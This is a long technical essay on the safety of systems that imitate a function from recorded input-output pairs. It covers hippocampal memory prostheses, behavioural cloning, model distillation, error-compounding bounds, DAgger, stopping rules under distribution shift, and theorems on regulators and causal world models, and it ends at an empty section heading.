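# Safety of systems that imitate a function without a model of how it works

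## What it means to copy a function without knowing how it works

Engineers can copy a function without knowing how the original works. They record the original's inputs and outputs, then fit a model that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Some brain implants, robot controllers and small language models are built this way. This raises a safety problem because a copy that matches the original on the recordings may behave differently when conditions change.

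A memory implant is a clear example. Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California (USC), designed it to stand in for a damaged part of the hippocampus, the brain region that turns short-term memories into long-term ones. The device takes in the electrical signals that reach the damaged part and sends on the signals that healthy tissue would have produced. Nobody can read the content of a memory from those signals. Berger compared this to translating from Spanish to French "without being able to understand either language" (USC, *Brain prosthesis aims to provide breakthrough for people struggling with memory loss*; Cookson, Financial Times, 2015).

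A translator of that kind might do well on sentences like the ones he had practised. His employer would worry that he would mistranslate an unfamiliar sentence and have no way of noticing.

Not knowing how a function works is a matter of degree. Berger's team knows a good deal about the hippocampus. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (Song, Harway and colleagues, 2014) describes the order in which signals pass through its regions, but calls the mechanism of the transformation "still largely unclear". A May 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, still describes the mechanisms of human memory as incompletely understood.

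### The common form

The thing that the builders copy is the source. It may be a brain circuit, a human expert, a control program or a larger model. It turns an input *x* into an output *f(x)* through some causal process, which is its mechanism, and builders' understanding means whatever the people making the copy know about that mechanism. They collect *n* recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. Then, from some family of adjustable functions, they pick the one with the smallest average error on the recordings:

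choose *g* to minimise (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*g(xᵢ)*, *f(xᵢ)*)

Here ℓ measures how far apart two outputs are, and the fitted *g* is the imitator. The expression contains no term for the mechanism, so the method works on sources that nobody can explain.

Fidelity is how closely the imitator's outputs match the source's on a stated set of inputs. Builders usually hold out some recordings from fitting and test on those. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), for example, compares the responses of a copied language model with the original's on a held-out set of prompts. If the held-out recordings come from the same pool as the rest, a high score is evidence of fidelity in the recorded conditions but little evidence of fidelity in others. An imitator is operating off-distribution when conditions differ from those the builders recorded. Its operating envelope is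 the range of conditions in which someone has shown that it works.

A copy that matches the original even off-distribution can still be unsafe, because it reproduces the original's faults. For example, if a driver brakes badly on ice, a perfect copy of that driver will do the same.

### What three kinds of imitator copy

A hippocampal prosthesis copies the step between two neighbouring regions of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. The recordings are spike trains, the times at which individual nerve cells fire. The copy is usually a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model, which predicts the firing of a group of CA1 cells from that of a group of CA3 cells. In early work on slices of rat brain, researchers could choose the inputs themselves. Plus' *Maths on the brain* (2003) describes them stimulating the tissue repeatedly and noting which input gave which output. With living patients, they have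 to use whatever inputs a memory task evokes. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, recorded from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. Useful recordings need a circuit that still works at least some of the time, which the people who most need the device lack. Errors can harm the patient directly, because stimulation can weaken memory as well as strengthen it.

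Behavioural cloning trains a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, to predict what an expert did in recorded situations. For a robot arm, the recordings might pair camera images and joint positions with a human operator's commands. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that demonstrations capture things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The builders don't need to know the expert's reasoning. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), they also don't need to know how the environment responds to actions, or the reward that defines the goal. When the policy controls a machine, its errors can damage nearby objects or injure people, such as passengers.

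Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026) traces the technique to work from 2006 on compressing classifiers. How much the student can copy depends on its builders' access to the teacher. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and builders who can see those probabilities train the student to match all of them. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, builders who can see only the teacher's text have less to train on, because the text shows only the token the teacher produced at each point. It doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. Even a company that owns the teacher and has all of its internal numbers may not know how it arrives at an answer. The student's errors affect its users, who may not know that they are using a copy.

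| | Hippocampal prosthesis | Behavioural cloning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Circuit between CA3 and CA1 | Human expert or existing controller | Larger or stronger model |
| Recorded input | CA3 spike trains | Situations the expert met | Prompts |
| Recorded output | CA1 spike trains | The expert's actions | The teacher's text or probabilities |
| Getting more recordings | Hard: few patients, short sessions | Possible, at the price of expert time | Usually easy: send more prompts |
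| Who bears an error first | The patient | People and objects nearby | The student's users |

The row on further recordings probably matters more for safety than it seems to, because builders who cannot query the source freely have to extrapolate its behavior under the conditions that worry them instead of observing it.

### Two meanings of "no understanding"

People who say that such a system works "without understanding" may mean that its builders do not know the source's mechanism, or that the system has no internal model, meaning no structure that represents how the relevant process works. Either can be true without the other.

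A system can imitate a function without a model of how it works, even when its builders understand the function well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planetary orbits with Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. It predicted well, even for solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the forces on the planets. Those forces followed no sensible law of gravity, and the law they implied changed with the subset of data used. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb.

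Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got the same general kind of network to represent Newtonian forces by supplying positions as continuous numbers instead of discrete bins, adding noise to the training inputs, and limiting the network to the most recent positions. Without that limit, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done, without using forces. So whether imitation produces an internal model can depend on fairly mundane design choices.

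The board game Othello provides the opposite case. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained only on lists of moves, without being shown the rules or the board. The researchers found a representation of the current board position inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the training data included championship games. Nobody has a full theory of how a champion chooses a move, yet the network still acquired an internal model. The example is only partial, because the model represents the board rather than the champion's reasoning, and the researchers knew the rules of Othello.

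Researchers also disagree about how much the Othello result shows. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks, when adapted to new tasks, tended to generalise from the set of legal next moves rather than the full board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and concluded that they do recover the board layout. Both findings can be right, because a network may represent the board and use that representation to predict the next move, yet rely on something cruder when it is trained for a different task.

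In both cases the researchers knew what a correct model would look like. Vafa and colleagues could recognise a nonsensical law of gravity because they knew the real one, and the Othello researchers knew what a board looks like. Nobody has equivalent knowledge of the hippocampus. The two meanings interact mainly because an internal model may help an imitator cope with new conditions, and builders' understanding of the function helps people find out whether the imitator has such a model.

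### Leaving the recorded conditions

New inputs can take an imitator outside the conditions in which its data were recorded. If a supermarket till names fruit from a camera image, using a model fitted to thousands of cashiers' entries, it will still display a name when a customer puts down the shop's first dragon fruit. An implant's inputs can shift even when nothing unusual has happened to the patient. Roeder and colleagues explain that the MIMO model requires the team to pick out, as closely as possible, the same neurons on the day of stimulation as on the day of recording. A permanent implant would have to cope with the same problem for years. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks for next-generation hippocampal prosthetics* (Mo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists compensation for drifting recordings among the requirements for such an implant.

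The imitator's own outputs can also change its later inputs, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. A phone keyboard, for example, suggests words using a model of how people type. Each suggestion is useful on its own, but if someone accepts the middle one twenty times in a row, each accepted word becomes part of the next input, and the phone ends up extending a sentence that no person would have begun. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in robots, where a slightly misaligned grasp leads to a view that the demonstrations never included. Such errors can compound, so an imitator with a low error on recorded actions may still fail in a closed loop.

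The surroundings that receive the outputs may also change. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical self-driving car, trained only on dry, sunny roads, that attempts a normal turn in a blizzard and crashes. The blizzard also alters the camera image, so this example combines changed surroundings with new inputs. Black ice on a clear morning changes the surroundings but not the inputs. The camera image matches the recordings, and the car steers as the human driver did on clear, dry mornings, but it slides on the ice.

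A device can compare an input with its recordings before it acts, but it may detect a change in its surroundings only after its output has had an effect. A device without feedback may never detect the change.

One possible safeguard is abstention, a rule that makes the imitating device stop or hand over control when its recordings no longer guide it. Goel and colleagues require that the rule rarely stop the device in the training conditions, and that in new conditions the device do about as well as the expert until it stops. The first requirement matters because a device that always stops would meet the second but be useless. The harm from stopping also varies. A car can often pull over, but a patient whose memory implant switches off is left with the damaged circuit.

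### Live computation and replay

Some devices described as copying a brain signal compute nothing from the patient's current activity. Roeder and colleagues contrast the MIMO model, which computes the stimulation live from ongoing firing, with their own memory decoding model. Their model uses a patient's recordings to produce fixed four-second patterns in advance, one for each of five picture categories (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles). During the test, a script that already specified the next picture selected the pattern.

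Replay has a safety advantage because strange inputs cannot cause strange outputs, and engineers can inspect everything the device will ever send before they switch it on. But it cannot adjust to the moment, and a person or another system has to choose the right pattern at the right time, even though daily life is unpredictable. Success with replay is therefore weak evidence that a live imitator generalises, and vice versa. Mo and colleagues also distinguish prostheses that copy spike codes from deep brain stimulation, which shifts the general activity of a network without reproducing any particular signal. They complain that people who conflate the two have repeatedly over-generalised from the results.

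### What the evidence has to settle

MIT Technology Review's *Memory Implants* (2013) raised the central doubt with Berger before any human trial. His equations came from his team's own experiments, so they might hold only for the tasks in those experiments. Berger agreed that this was possible, but argued that the brain's anatomy and physics restrict how the hippocampus can transform a signal, so a model fitted to some conditions should work for many others. His argument relies on knowing the limits of *f* without knowing *f* itself. Whether such limits are tight enough has to be tested, and the answer may well differ between a brain circuit, a human driver and a language model.

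Berger said he would be happy with a device that worked for "half the conditions that most people live in". Such a device could be well worth having for somebody with severe memory loss, provided that someone knows which half. The patient may have trouble telling, because people don't notice the absence of a memory that never formed. Any system that imitates a function therefore needs evidence of which unrecorded conditions it stays safe in and, for the others, whether anyone can find out that it is unsafe before it does harm.

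## Theory: what a good fit to recordings guarantees

Mathematicians can prove some things about an imitator from how well it fits its recordings, but each proof assumes something about the source or about future inputs. Builders who forget these assumptions can greatly overestimate what a good fit guarantees.

### Single predictions

Suppose a source outputs min(x, 1). It passes on inputs up to 1 unchanged and outputs 1 for any larger input, much as an amplifier has a maximum volume. Engineers record it for inputs between 0 and 1 and fit the line y = x. The line has zero error on every recording and would have zero error on any held-out recordings from the same range. But for an input of 3, the source would output 1 and the line would output 3.

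No number of additional recordings between 0 and 1 would help, because the line and the true function are identical there. A single recording at x = 2 would rule out the line, and so would knowing that the source cannot output more than 1, which an engineer might learn from its power supply. Berger relied on knowledge of this kind when he argued that the brain's anatomy limits how the hippocampus can transform a signal.

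A good fit does guarantee something about new inputs from the same pool as the recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a standard version. It assumes *n* independent recordings and a family of |Π| candidate functions, one of which is exactly right. The best-fitting candidate will then be wrong on a share of new inputs no larger than roughly

ln(|Π|/δ) / *n*

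where δ is the chance that the recordings happen to be unrepresentative. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ = 5%, that comes to about 0.2%.

This figure is an average over the pool, so it can hide errors concentrated in one kind of input. If emergencies make up 0.1% of the pool, an imitator could get every emergency wrong and still be well within the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover an input of 3, which was never in the pool.

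### Inputs that exercise the whole source

Many sources have memory, so their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. A recording of such a source may not be enough to determine its behavior, even if it covers the right range of inputs.

Imagine a technician records a heater while its dial stays at 5, and the heat output is 5 throughout. The output might equal the current setting, the previous setting, or three times the current setting minus twice the previous one, since 15 − 10 is 5. All three rules fit the recording perfectly, but when somebody turns the dial to 6, the rules predict outputs of 6, 5 and 8 respectively.

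Engineers who fit models to recorded inputs and outputs, a field called system identification, have a precise test for whether an input varied enough. An input sequence *u* is persistently exciting of order *K* if no fixed linear rule links every run of *K* consecutive values. In other words, no weights except all zeros satisfy

η₀*u*(*t*) + η₁*u*(*t*+1) + … + η₍K₋₁₎*u*(*t*+*K*−1) = 0

at every time *t* in the recording. The heater's dial fails at order 2, because each setting minus the one before is always zero. A pure sine wave fails at order 3, because each value follows from the previous two. Random inputs pass at high orders if the recording is long enough.

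For linear sources, this test leads to a strong guarantee. A linear source keeps a memory of *n* numbers, and its next memory and its output are both weighted sums of its current memory and input. *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2025) explains the guarantee, which the control theorist Jan Willems and colleagues proved. If the inputs can steer the memory to any value, and the recorded input is persistently exciting of order *n* + *L*, then every stretch of *L* inputs and outputs that the source could produce is a weighted sum of stretches in the recording.

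Engineers can therefore predict or control the source directly from the recording. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) describes this as replacing a parametric description of the system with data. The recording can be short. For a source with one input and a memory of four numbers, 27 time steps can be enough to determine every possible ten-step stretch of its behavior.

Shakouri and colleagues also proved the converse. If an input falls short of order *n* + *L*, there is some linear source for which the recording does not fully determine the behavior. Such an input may still be enough for a particular source, but the engineers would have to know something about that source to be sure. According to *A note on input signal generators* (2026), the recording is never enough if the input's order is below *L*. Between *L* and *L* + *n*, whether it is enough can depend on the source's state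 when recording began.

The lemma's guarantee is about as strong as copying without understanding allows, because engineers can check the inputs without knowing the source's inner workings. But they do need to know that the source is linear and roughly how much memory it has. For example, random inputs between 0 and 1 are persistently exciting, and over that range the source that outputs min(x, 1) behaves exactly like a linear one. An engineer who assumed it was linear and applied the lemma would seem to have proved that y = x, but at x = 3 the source outputs 1.

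Researchers have extended the lemma to some kinds of non-linear source, but I don't expect it to help much with the hippocampus, whose transformation Song and colleagues had to model as non-linear.

 And because researchers cannot choose a living patient's inputs, they cannot make sure that the recordings exercise everything the implant will have to reproduce.

### Errors that change the next input

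So far we have assumed that the imitator's outputs do not affect its inputs. In a closed loop they do, and for this case behavioural cloning has a well-known worst-case bound that takes only a few steps to derive.

An imitator performs a task of *H* steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1. For a car, the penalty might be 1 if the car is off the road and 0 if it is on the road. In the situations the expert met, the imitator picks a different action from the expert on an average fraction ε of steps.

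1. Until the imitator makes its first error, it meets the same situations as the expert, so ε still applies.
2. The chance of at least one error in *H* steps is therefore at most ε*H*.
3. After an error, the recordings may be no guide, so assume the worst: every remaining step costs 1. That adds at most *H*.
4. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives an expected extra cost of at most ε*H*².

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) credits this bound to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. For ε = 0.001 and *H* = 1,000, the bound is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. The total cost of a 1,000-step task cannot exceed 1,000 anyway, so the bound rules out nothing, even though the imitator agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 10, the builders would need an error rate of one in 100,000.

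Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen which shows that the worst case is not just the result of a loose proof. In the example, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. One slip makes every later item wrong until another slip makes them right again. With an error rate of 0.001, their formula gives about 284 expected mistakes in 1,000 steps. If someone corrected each item before the program predicted the next, the expected number would be one.

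More recordings of the same kind may not help much. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. Training on more of the human expert's laps did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all very similar and showed little about recovering from mistakes. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A program trained to imitate the expert sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of how to get free.

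### Asking the expert about the imitator's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's answers in the situations that the imitator gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the builders train a policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The builders run that policy and record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
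3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action he or she would have taken.
4. The builders add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

In early rounds, the builders can let the expert take some actions so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better policy would never reach.

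The bound for DAgger depends on a recovery cost, *u*, which is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the imitator performs the first part of the task and the expert finishes it. Extending the imitator's part by one step changes who chooses a single action, so the expected cost rises by at most *u* times the chance that the two would act differently. After *H* such changes, the imitator performs the whole task, and the total extra cost is at most *u*ε*H*, where ε is the error rate in situations that the imitator itself reaches. DAgger trains the imitator to reduce this error rate.

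The full theorem adds a constant that does not grow with *H*, and it needs a number of training rounds roughly proportional to *uH*. Leaving out that constant, the two bounds compare as follows for ε = 0.001 and *u* = 5:

| Steps (*H*) | Largest possible cost | Cloning bound (ε*H*²) | DAgger bound (*u*ε*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
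| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 50 |

The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because the same ε may be harder to reach on the wider range of situations it collects. The size of *u* also depends on the task, and no algorithm can make it small. A driver who drifts towards the edge of a lane can steer back within seconds, so *u* is small. If the lane runs along a cliff, one wrong action may ruin the rest of the journey, in which case *u* is close to *H* and the bound is again εH².

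In the racing game, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long. But the method requires letting an imperfect imitator make mistakes, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road. It also requires knowing what the source would have done after those mistakes. In distillation, builders can easily find out by having the teacher model continue text that the student wrote. For a memory implant, they would need to know how healthy tissue would have responded after the implant's errors, and a patient with a damaged circuit cannot provide that.

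### Training on log loss

Foster and colleagues showed that much of the gap between cloning from fixed recordings and methods like DAgger comes from how builders measure the fit. For more than a decade, many researchers had taken the *H*² bound to mean that such cloning is fundamentally worse.

The older analysis counts errors: each action either matches the expert's or doesn't. Log loss instead looks at the probability *p* that the imitator gave to the expert's actual action, and charges ln(1/*p*). An imitator that gave the right action 90% pays about 0.1, while one that gave it 1% pays about 4.6. Language models already train on this loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most

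8*R* · ln(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

where *n* is now the number of complete demonstrations and *R* is the largest possible total cost of a run. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the extra cost is at most 1.4% of *R*, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps. The chance that the imitator and the expert disagree at least once during a run is the same whichever one acts while the other predicts, because both are in identical situations until they first disagree. The chance of disagreement on recordings of the expert's runs therefore limits how often the imitator goes wrong in its own runs. Training on log loss makes this chance shrink as demonstrations accumulate.

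This doesn't contradict the older bound. An imitator that really does err on 0.1% of steps may still fail badly over 1,000 steps. The newer result is that, with enough demonstrations, builders who train on log loss should not end up with such an imitator, provided that several conditions hold:

- The family of candidate policies contains the expert's policy exactly.
- The total cost *R* stays fixed as runs get longer. If every step can cost up to 1, then *R* = *H* and the bound grows in proportion to *H*.
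- The imitator uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| also grows with *H*, and the bound can become quadratic again.
- The expert does not act at random. For experts who do, the error falls more slowly with more data, and if every step can carry a cost, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with *H*².

When the expert is consistent and the parameters are shared, Foster and colleagues also proved that no method that queries the expert can do better across all families of policies. They caution that this result may not account for practical complications, such as a policy family that doesn't contain the expert's policy.

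*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when no candidate can represent the source exactly, and gives distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. It measures error as a distance between the source's distribution of whole sequences and the imitator's. In some problems, the family contains a candidate at a small distance from the source, but the standard method, training on log loss, selects one whose distance is larger by a factor that grows with *H*.

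Rohatgi and colleagues found that changes to the training objective can limit the damage, but any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token still leaves a factor that grows in proportion to *H*. A different method avoids this growth but takes far too much computation to be practical. They also showed, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can avoid the problem entirely, even for a simplified class of language models.

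### Continuous actions

The bounds above rely on the imitator matching the expert exactly on most steps. A language model can do that because it picks each token from a fixed list. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so an imitator may always be within a hundredth of a degree of the expert's angle but never match it exactly. If every inexact match counts as an error, its error rate is 100% and the bounds guarantee nothing.

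For continuous actions, the key factor is whether small errors shrink or grow. An error that grows by 10% a step is about 13,800 times larger after 100 steps (1.1¹⁰⁰). At that rate, a car that starts a tenth of a millimetre off its line would end up nearly 1.4 metres off.

Errors can grow like this because a good expert rarely shows how to correct them. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate the problem with a system whose sign is unknown. Suppose an error *e* becomes either 1.1*e* or −1.1*e* at the next step, plus the imitator's correction, and the imitator can't tell from the recordings which sign is right. If it corrects by *k* times the error, the error is multiplied by *k* + 1.1 in one case and *k* − 1.1 in the other. No choice of *k* makes both smaller than 1.1 in size. A correction that removes the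 error in one case more than doubles it in the other.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that trouble can arise even in stable systems, where disturbances die away if nobody does anything, unlike those of a broom balanced on a hand. They constructed two stable systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable. The imitator cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in, and the actions that suit one destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the expert.

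In such problems, the error in use can exceed the error on the recordings by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05ᴴ (about 130 after 100 steps) until it reaches a ceiling. This result applies to simple policies, meaning smooth ones that respond only to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. More complicated policies, including those that commit to several actions at a time, can sometimes avoid this growth. If the system may be unstable without the expert, the factor can grow as 2ᴴ, and no method that uses only the expert's recordings can prevent that.

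Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their stable systems. As training went on, a cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell while its error in use rose. Random commands did better than any of the trained policies. The researchers designed the system to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often real robots behave this way. But it shows that builders cannot rely on a falling held-out error as a sign that a device is getting safer.

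Builders can prevent the exponential growth in two ways. If they know how the system responds to actions, they can reject any policy that would destabilise it, even if they don't know how the expert chooses actions. Otherwise, they can improve the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert can recover from small disturbances and the recorded states are well spread, which roughly means that they vary smoothly in every direction instead of following a few narrow paths.

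Builders can create some of that spread deliberately by adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that this is enough in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't require anyone to run the imitator or consult the expert again. It also doesn't require full persistence of excitation, because the noise moves the system in the directions in which the imitator's errors would grow, and the other directions matter much less.

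### Deciding when to stop

All of these guarantees assume that the environment responds to actions the same way during use as it did during recording. Goel and colleagues dropped that assumption and point out that if the new environment leads to states that never occurred in training, even unlimited demonstrations cannot determine what the expert would do there. Two candidate experts can act identically in every recorded state but differently in every new one, so the recordings provide no basis for choosing between them.

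The functions y = x and y = min(x, 1) are a pair of this kind. The recordings cannot show which is right, but a device that holds both can notice that they agree at x = 0.5 and disagree at x = 3. Goel and colleagues' method, SeqRejectron, turns this idea into a stopping rule. In its simplest version:

1. The builders keep every candidate policy that reproduces all of the expert's recorded actions.
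2. They pick any one of these to control the device.
3. They choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. Before each action, the device compares the controlling policy's choice with the validators' choices, and it stops at the first disagreement.

To choose the validators, the builders need recordings of the expert in the new environment. These can be unlabelled, showing the states the expert passed through but not the actions. Dashcam videos from a new city, for example, show where drivers went but not how they turned the wheel. The builders choose validators that, on nearly all of these runs, disagree with the controlling policy at least as early as any other surviving candidate would. Since the expert's own policy is among the candidates, the device will usually stop before it departs from what the expert would have done. If the builders accept validators that react too late on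 5% of the runs, 20 validators are enough, however long the task is.

Goel and colleagues call their two requirements completeness (rarely stopping in the training environment) and soundness (little extra cost in the new environment before stopping). They proved that the error on each requirement shrinks as the number of runs grows, but their bounds require too many runs to use directly. With a million candidate policies, reducing both errors to 5% with 95% confidence would take more than eight million labelled runs and as many unlabelled ones.

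In practice, an approximate version did well with 30 labelled demonstrations. Goel and colleagues ran tests in which the expert took over after a stop. On a simulated pendulum made 40% heavier, the method recovered 99.8% of the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert. With the original pendulum, it handed over in only 2.4% of runs. On a simulated two-legged walker with much weaker motors, it recovered 51% of the gap.

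The method depends on validators that can disagree. In one setting of the Atari game Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, so policies trained only to copy it all took that action, and the device never stopped. The validators would also agree if engineers considered only straight lines for the source that outputs min(x, 1). The only line that fits the recordings is y = x, so all the validators would give the same wrong answer at x = 3. Engineers therefore need to know enough about the source to include the right alternatives.

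The rule also fails when new conditions produce states that look familiar, as with the car on black ice. When Goel and colleagues shoved the walker once at the start, stopping did not help because the later states resembled those in training.

### When there is no safe state to stop in

Soundness counts only what goes wrong before the device stops. That makes sense for a car that can pull over. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and finishes the task, but they assume the expert is always available and can be called without penalty. For a memory implant, the expert is the healthy circuit, which the patient lacks, so stopping the implant leaves the damaged circuit in control.

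Stopping the implant in unfamiliar conditions helps the patient only if leaving it on would do more harm than good on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient forgets 60 out of 100 things without the implant. In unfamiliar conditions, the implant might still reduce this to 40, or it might disrupt memory and raise it to 80. Stopping is better only if the chance of disruption is above 50%. If the chance is 5%, the patient would forget 42 things on average with the implant on, 18 fewer than with it stopped.

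SeqRejectron's validators don't estimate that chance. They show that plausible copies of the source disagree, and the harm from a disagreement could range from trivial to serious. There is also no firm limit on how often the device will stop in a new environment. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a large change could make it stop in nearly every run. If a patient moved house or changed jobs, the implant might be off for most of the day.

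The unlabelled recordings are also a problem, because they would have to come from a working hippocampus in the patient's new conditions. Designers could instead have the implant fall back on weaker stimulation or a fixed pattern when its validators give different results. They would then need separate evidence that the fallback is safer than both the live model and the damaged circuit.

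## Theory: whether coping with change requires a causal model

The bounds for cloning depend on how well an imitator fits its recordings and on what its builders assume about the source. Other researchers have asked what an imitator must contain to cope with new conditions. If it needs an internal model of what causes what, lacking one would be a warning sign.

### The good regulator theorem

An early answer came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. The event and the response together determine the outcome. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same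 event in the same way.

The proof starts with a regulator whose responses to one event sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator may still vary between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this variation achieves nothing, and removing it leaves exactly one response to each event.

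Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this is a very weak sense of "model", because a device that passes its input through would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system perfectly, so it never has to infer that state. And a regulator can count as good even if the outcome it reliably produces is bad. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F.

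Wentworth proved a stronger result for a regulator that has to store information before it receives its task. If storage must be kept to a minimum and the possible tasks are varied enough, the best regulator stores exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given its observations. Similarly, a taxi driver who has to put the map away before hearing the destination needs to remember the street layout, whereas a list of turns would be enough if the driver already knew the destination.

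*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, so the result gives builders little reason to expect a useful model inside a device.

Feedback can also take the place of a model. In the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway points out that a room thermostat measures only the room's temperature and would work just as well with a heater twice as powerful. It copes with the change without representing heaters. A memory implant cannot rely on feedback in this way if it has no quick way to measure whether a memory formed.

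### A marker and a disease

Suppose that 45% of a hospital's patients have both a disease and a certain marker in their blood, 45% have neither, 5% have only the disease, and 5% have only the marker. The disease might cause the marker, as an infection causes antibodies, or the marker might be a toxin that causes the disease.

Both explanations fit the hospital's records perfectly, but they differ about what happens when someone intervenes:

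| | Disease causes marker | Marker causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| Disease among recorded patients with the marker | 90% | 90% |
| Disease after someone forces the marker on in everyone | 50% | 90% |
| Marker after someone cures the disease in everyone | 10% | 50% |

Builders could fit an imitator to the decisions of doctors who treat patients with the marker. If the hospital then opened a ward where every patient takes a drug that raises the marker, the imitator would treat all of them. If the marker causes the disease, 90% of them would need treatment, but if the disease causes the marker, only half would. The builders could not find out which to expect by collecting more records from the old wards.

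### Coping with interventions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent able to cope with enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what. Their setting is as follows:

- The environment consists of variables that affect one another, such as diseases, symptoms and test results.
- The agent sees some of these variables and makes a decision. Its score depends on the decision and on the variables.
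- The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the score. Diagnosis fits this description, since naming a disease doesn't change it.
- Somebody changes the environment and tells the agent what the change was. The agent has to decide well without any practice in the new conditions.

The agent's regret, δ, is the gap between its expected score and the best expected score possible in the changed environment.

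The changes are local interventions, which replace a variable's value *v* with *f*(*v*), where the rule *f* depends only on that value. For example, a local intervention can set the marker to "present" in everyone, add two degrees to every temperature, or swap yes and no. A mixture picks one of several local interventions at random with stated probabilities. Richens and Everitt used these because people can define them without knowing the causal structure. A rule that depends on another variable, such as "give the disease to everyone with the marker", would create a loop if the disease causes the marker.

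Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, an observer could work out from its decisions alone the full causal model of everything that influences the score, including variables the agent never sees. If the regret is small but not zero, the observer gets an approximate model. Its errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links.

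The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. It has exceptions, but they require finely tuned coincidences. For example, a variable might change the spread of outcomes without changing their average, and so never affect the best decision.

The converse also holds. An agent with an accurate causal model can work out the best decision after any of these interventions and for any score that depends on the model's variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret is small. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent can use a causal model even if nobody tells it what has changed. The agent tracks the probabilities of the possible changes and the possible states, and plans for both.

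### Finding where the decision switches

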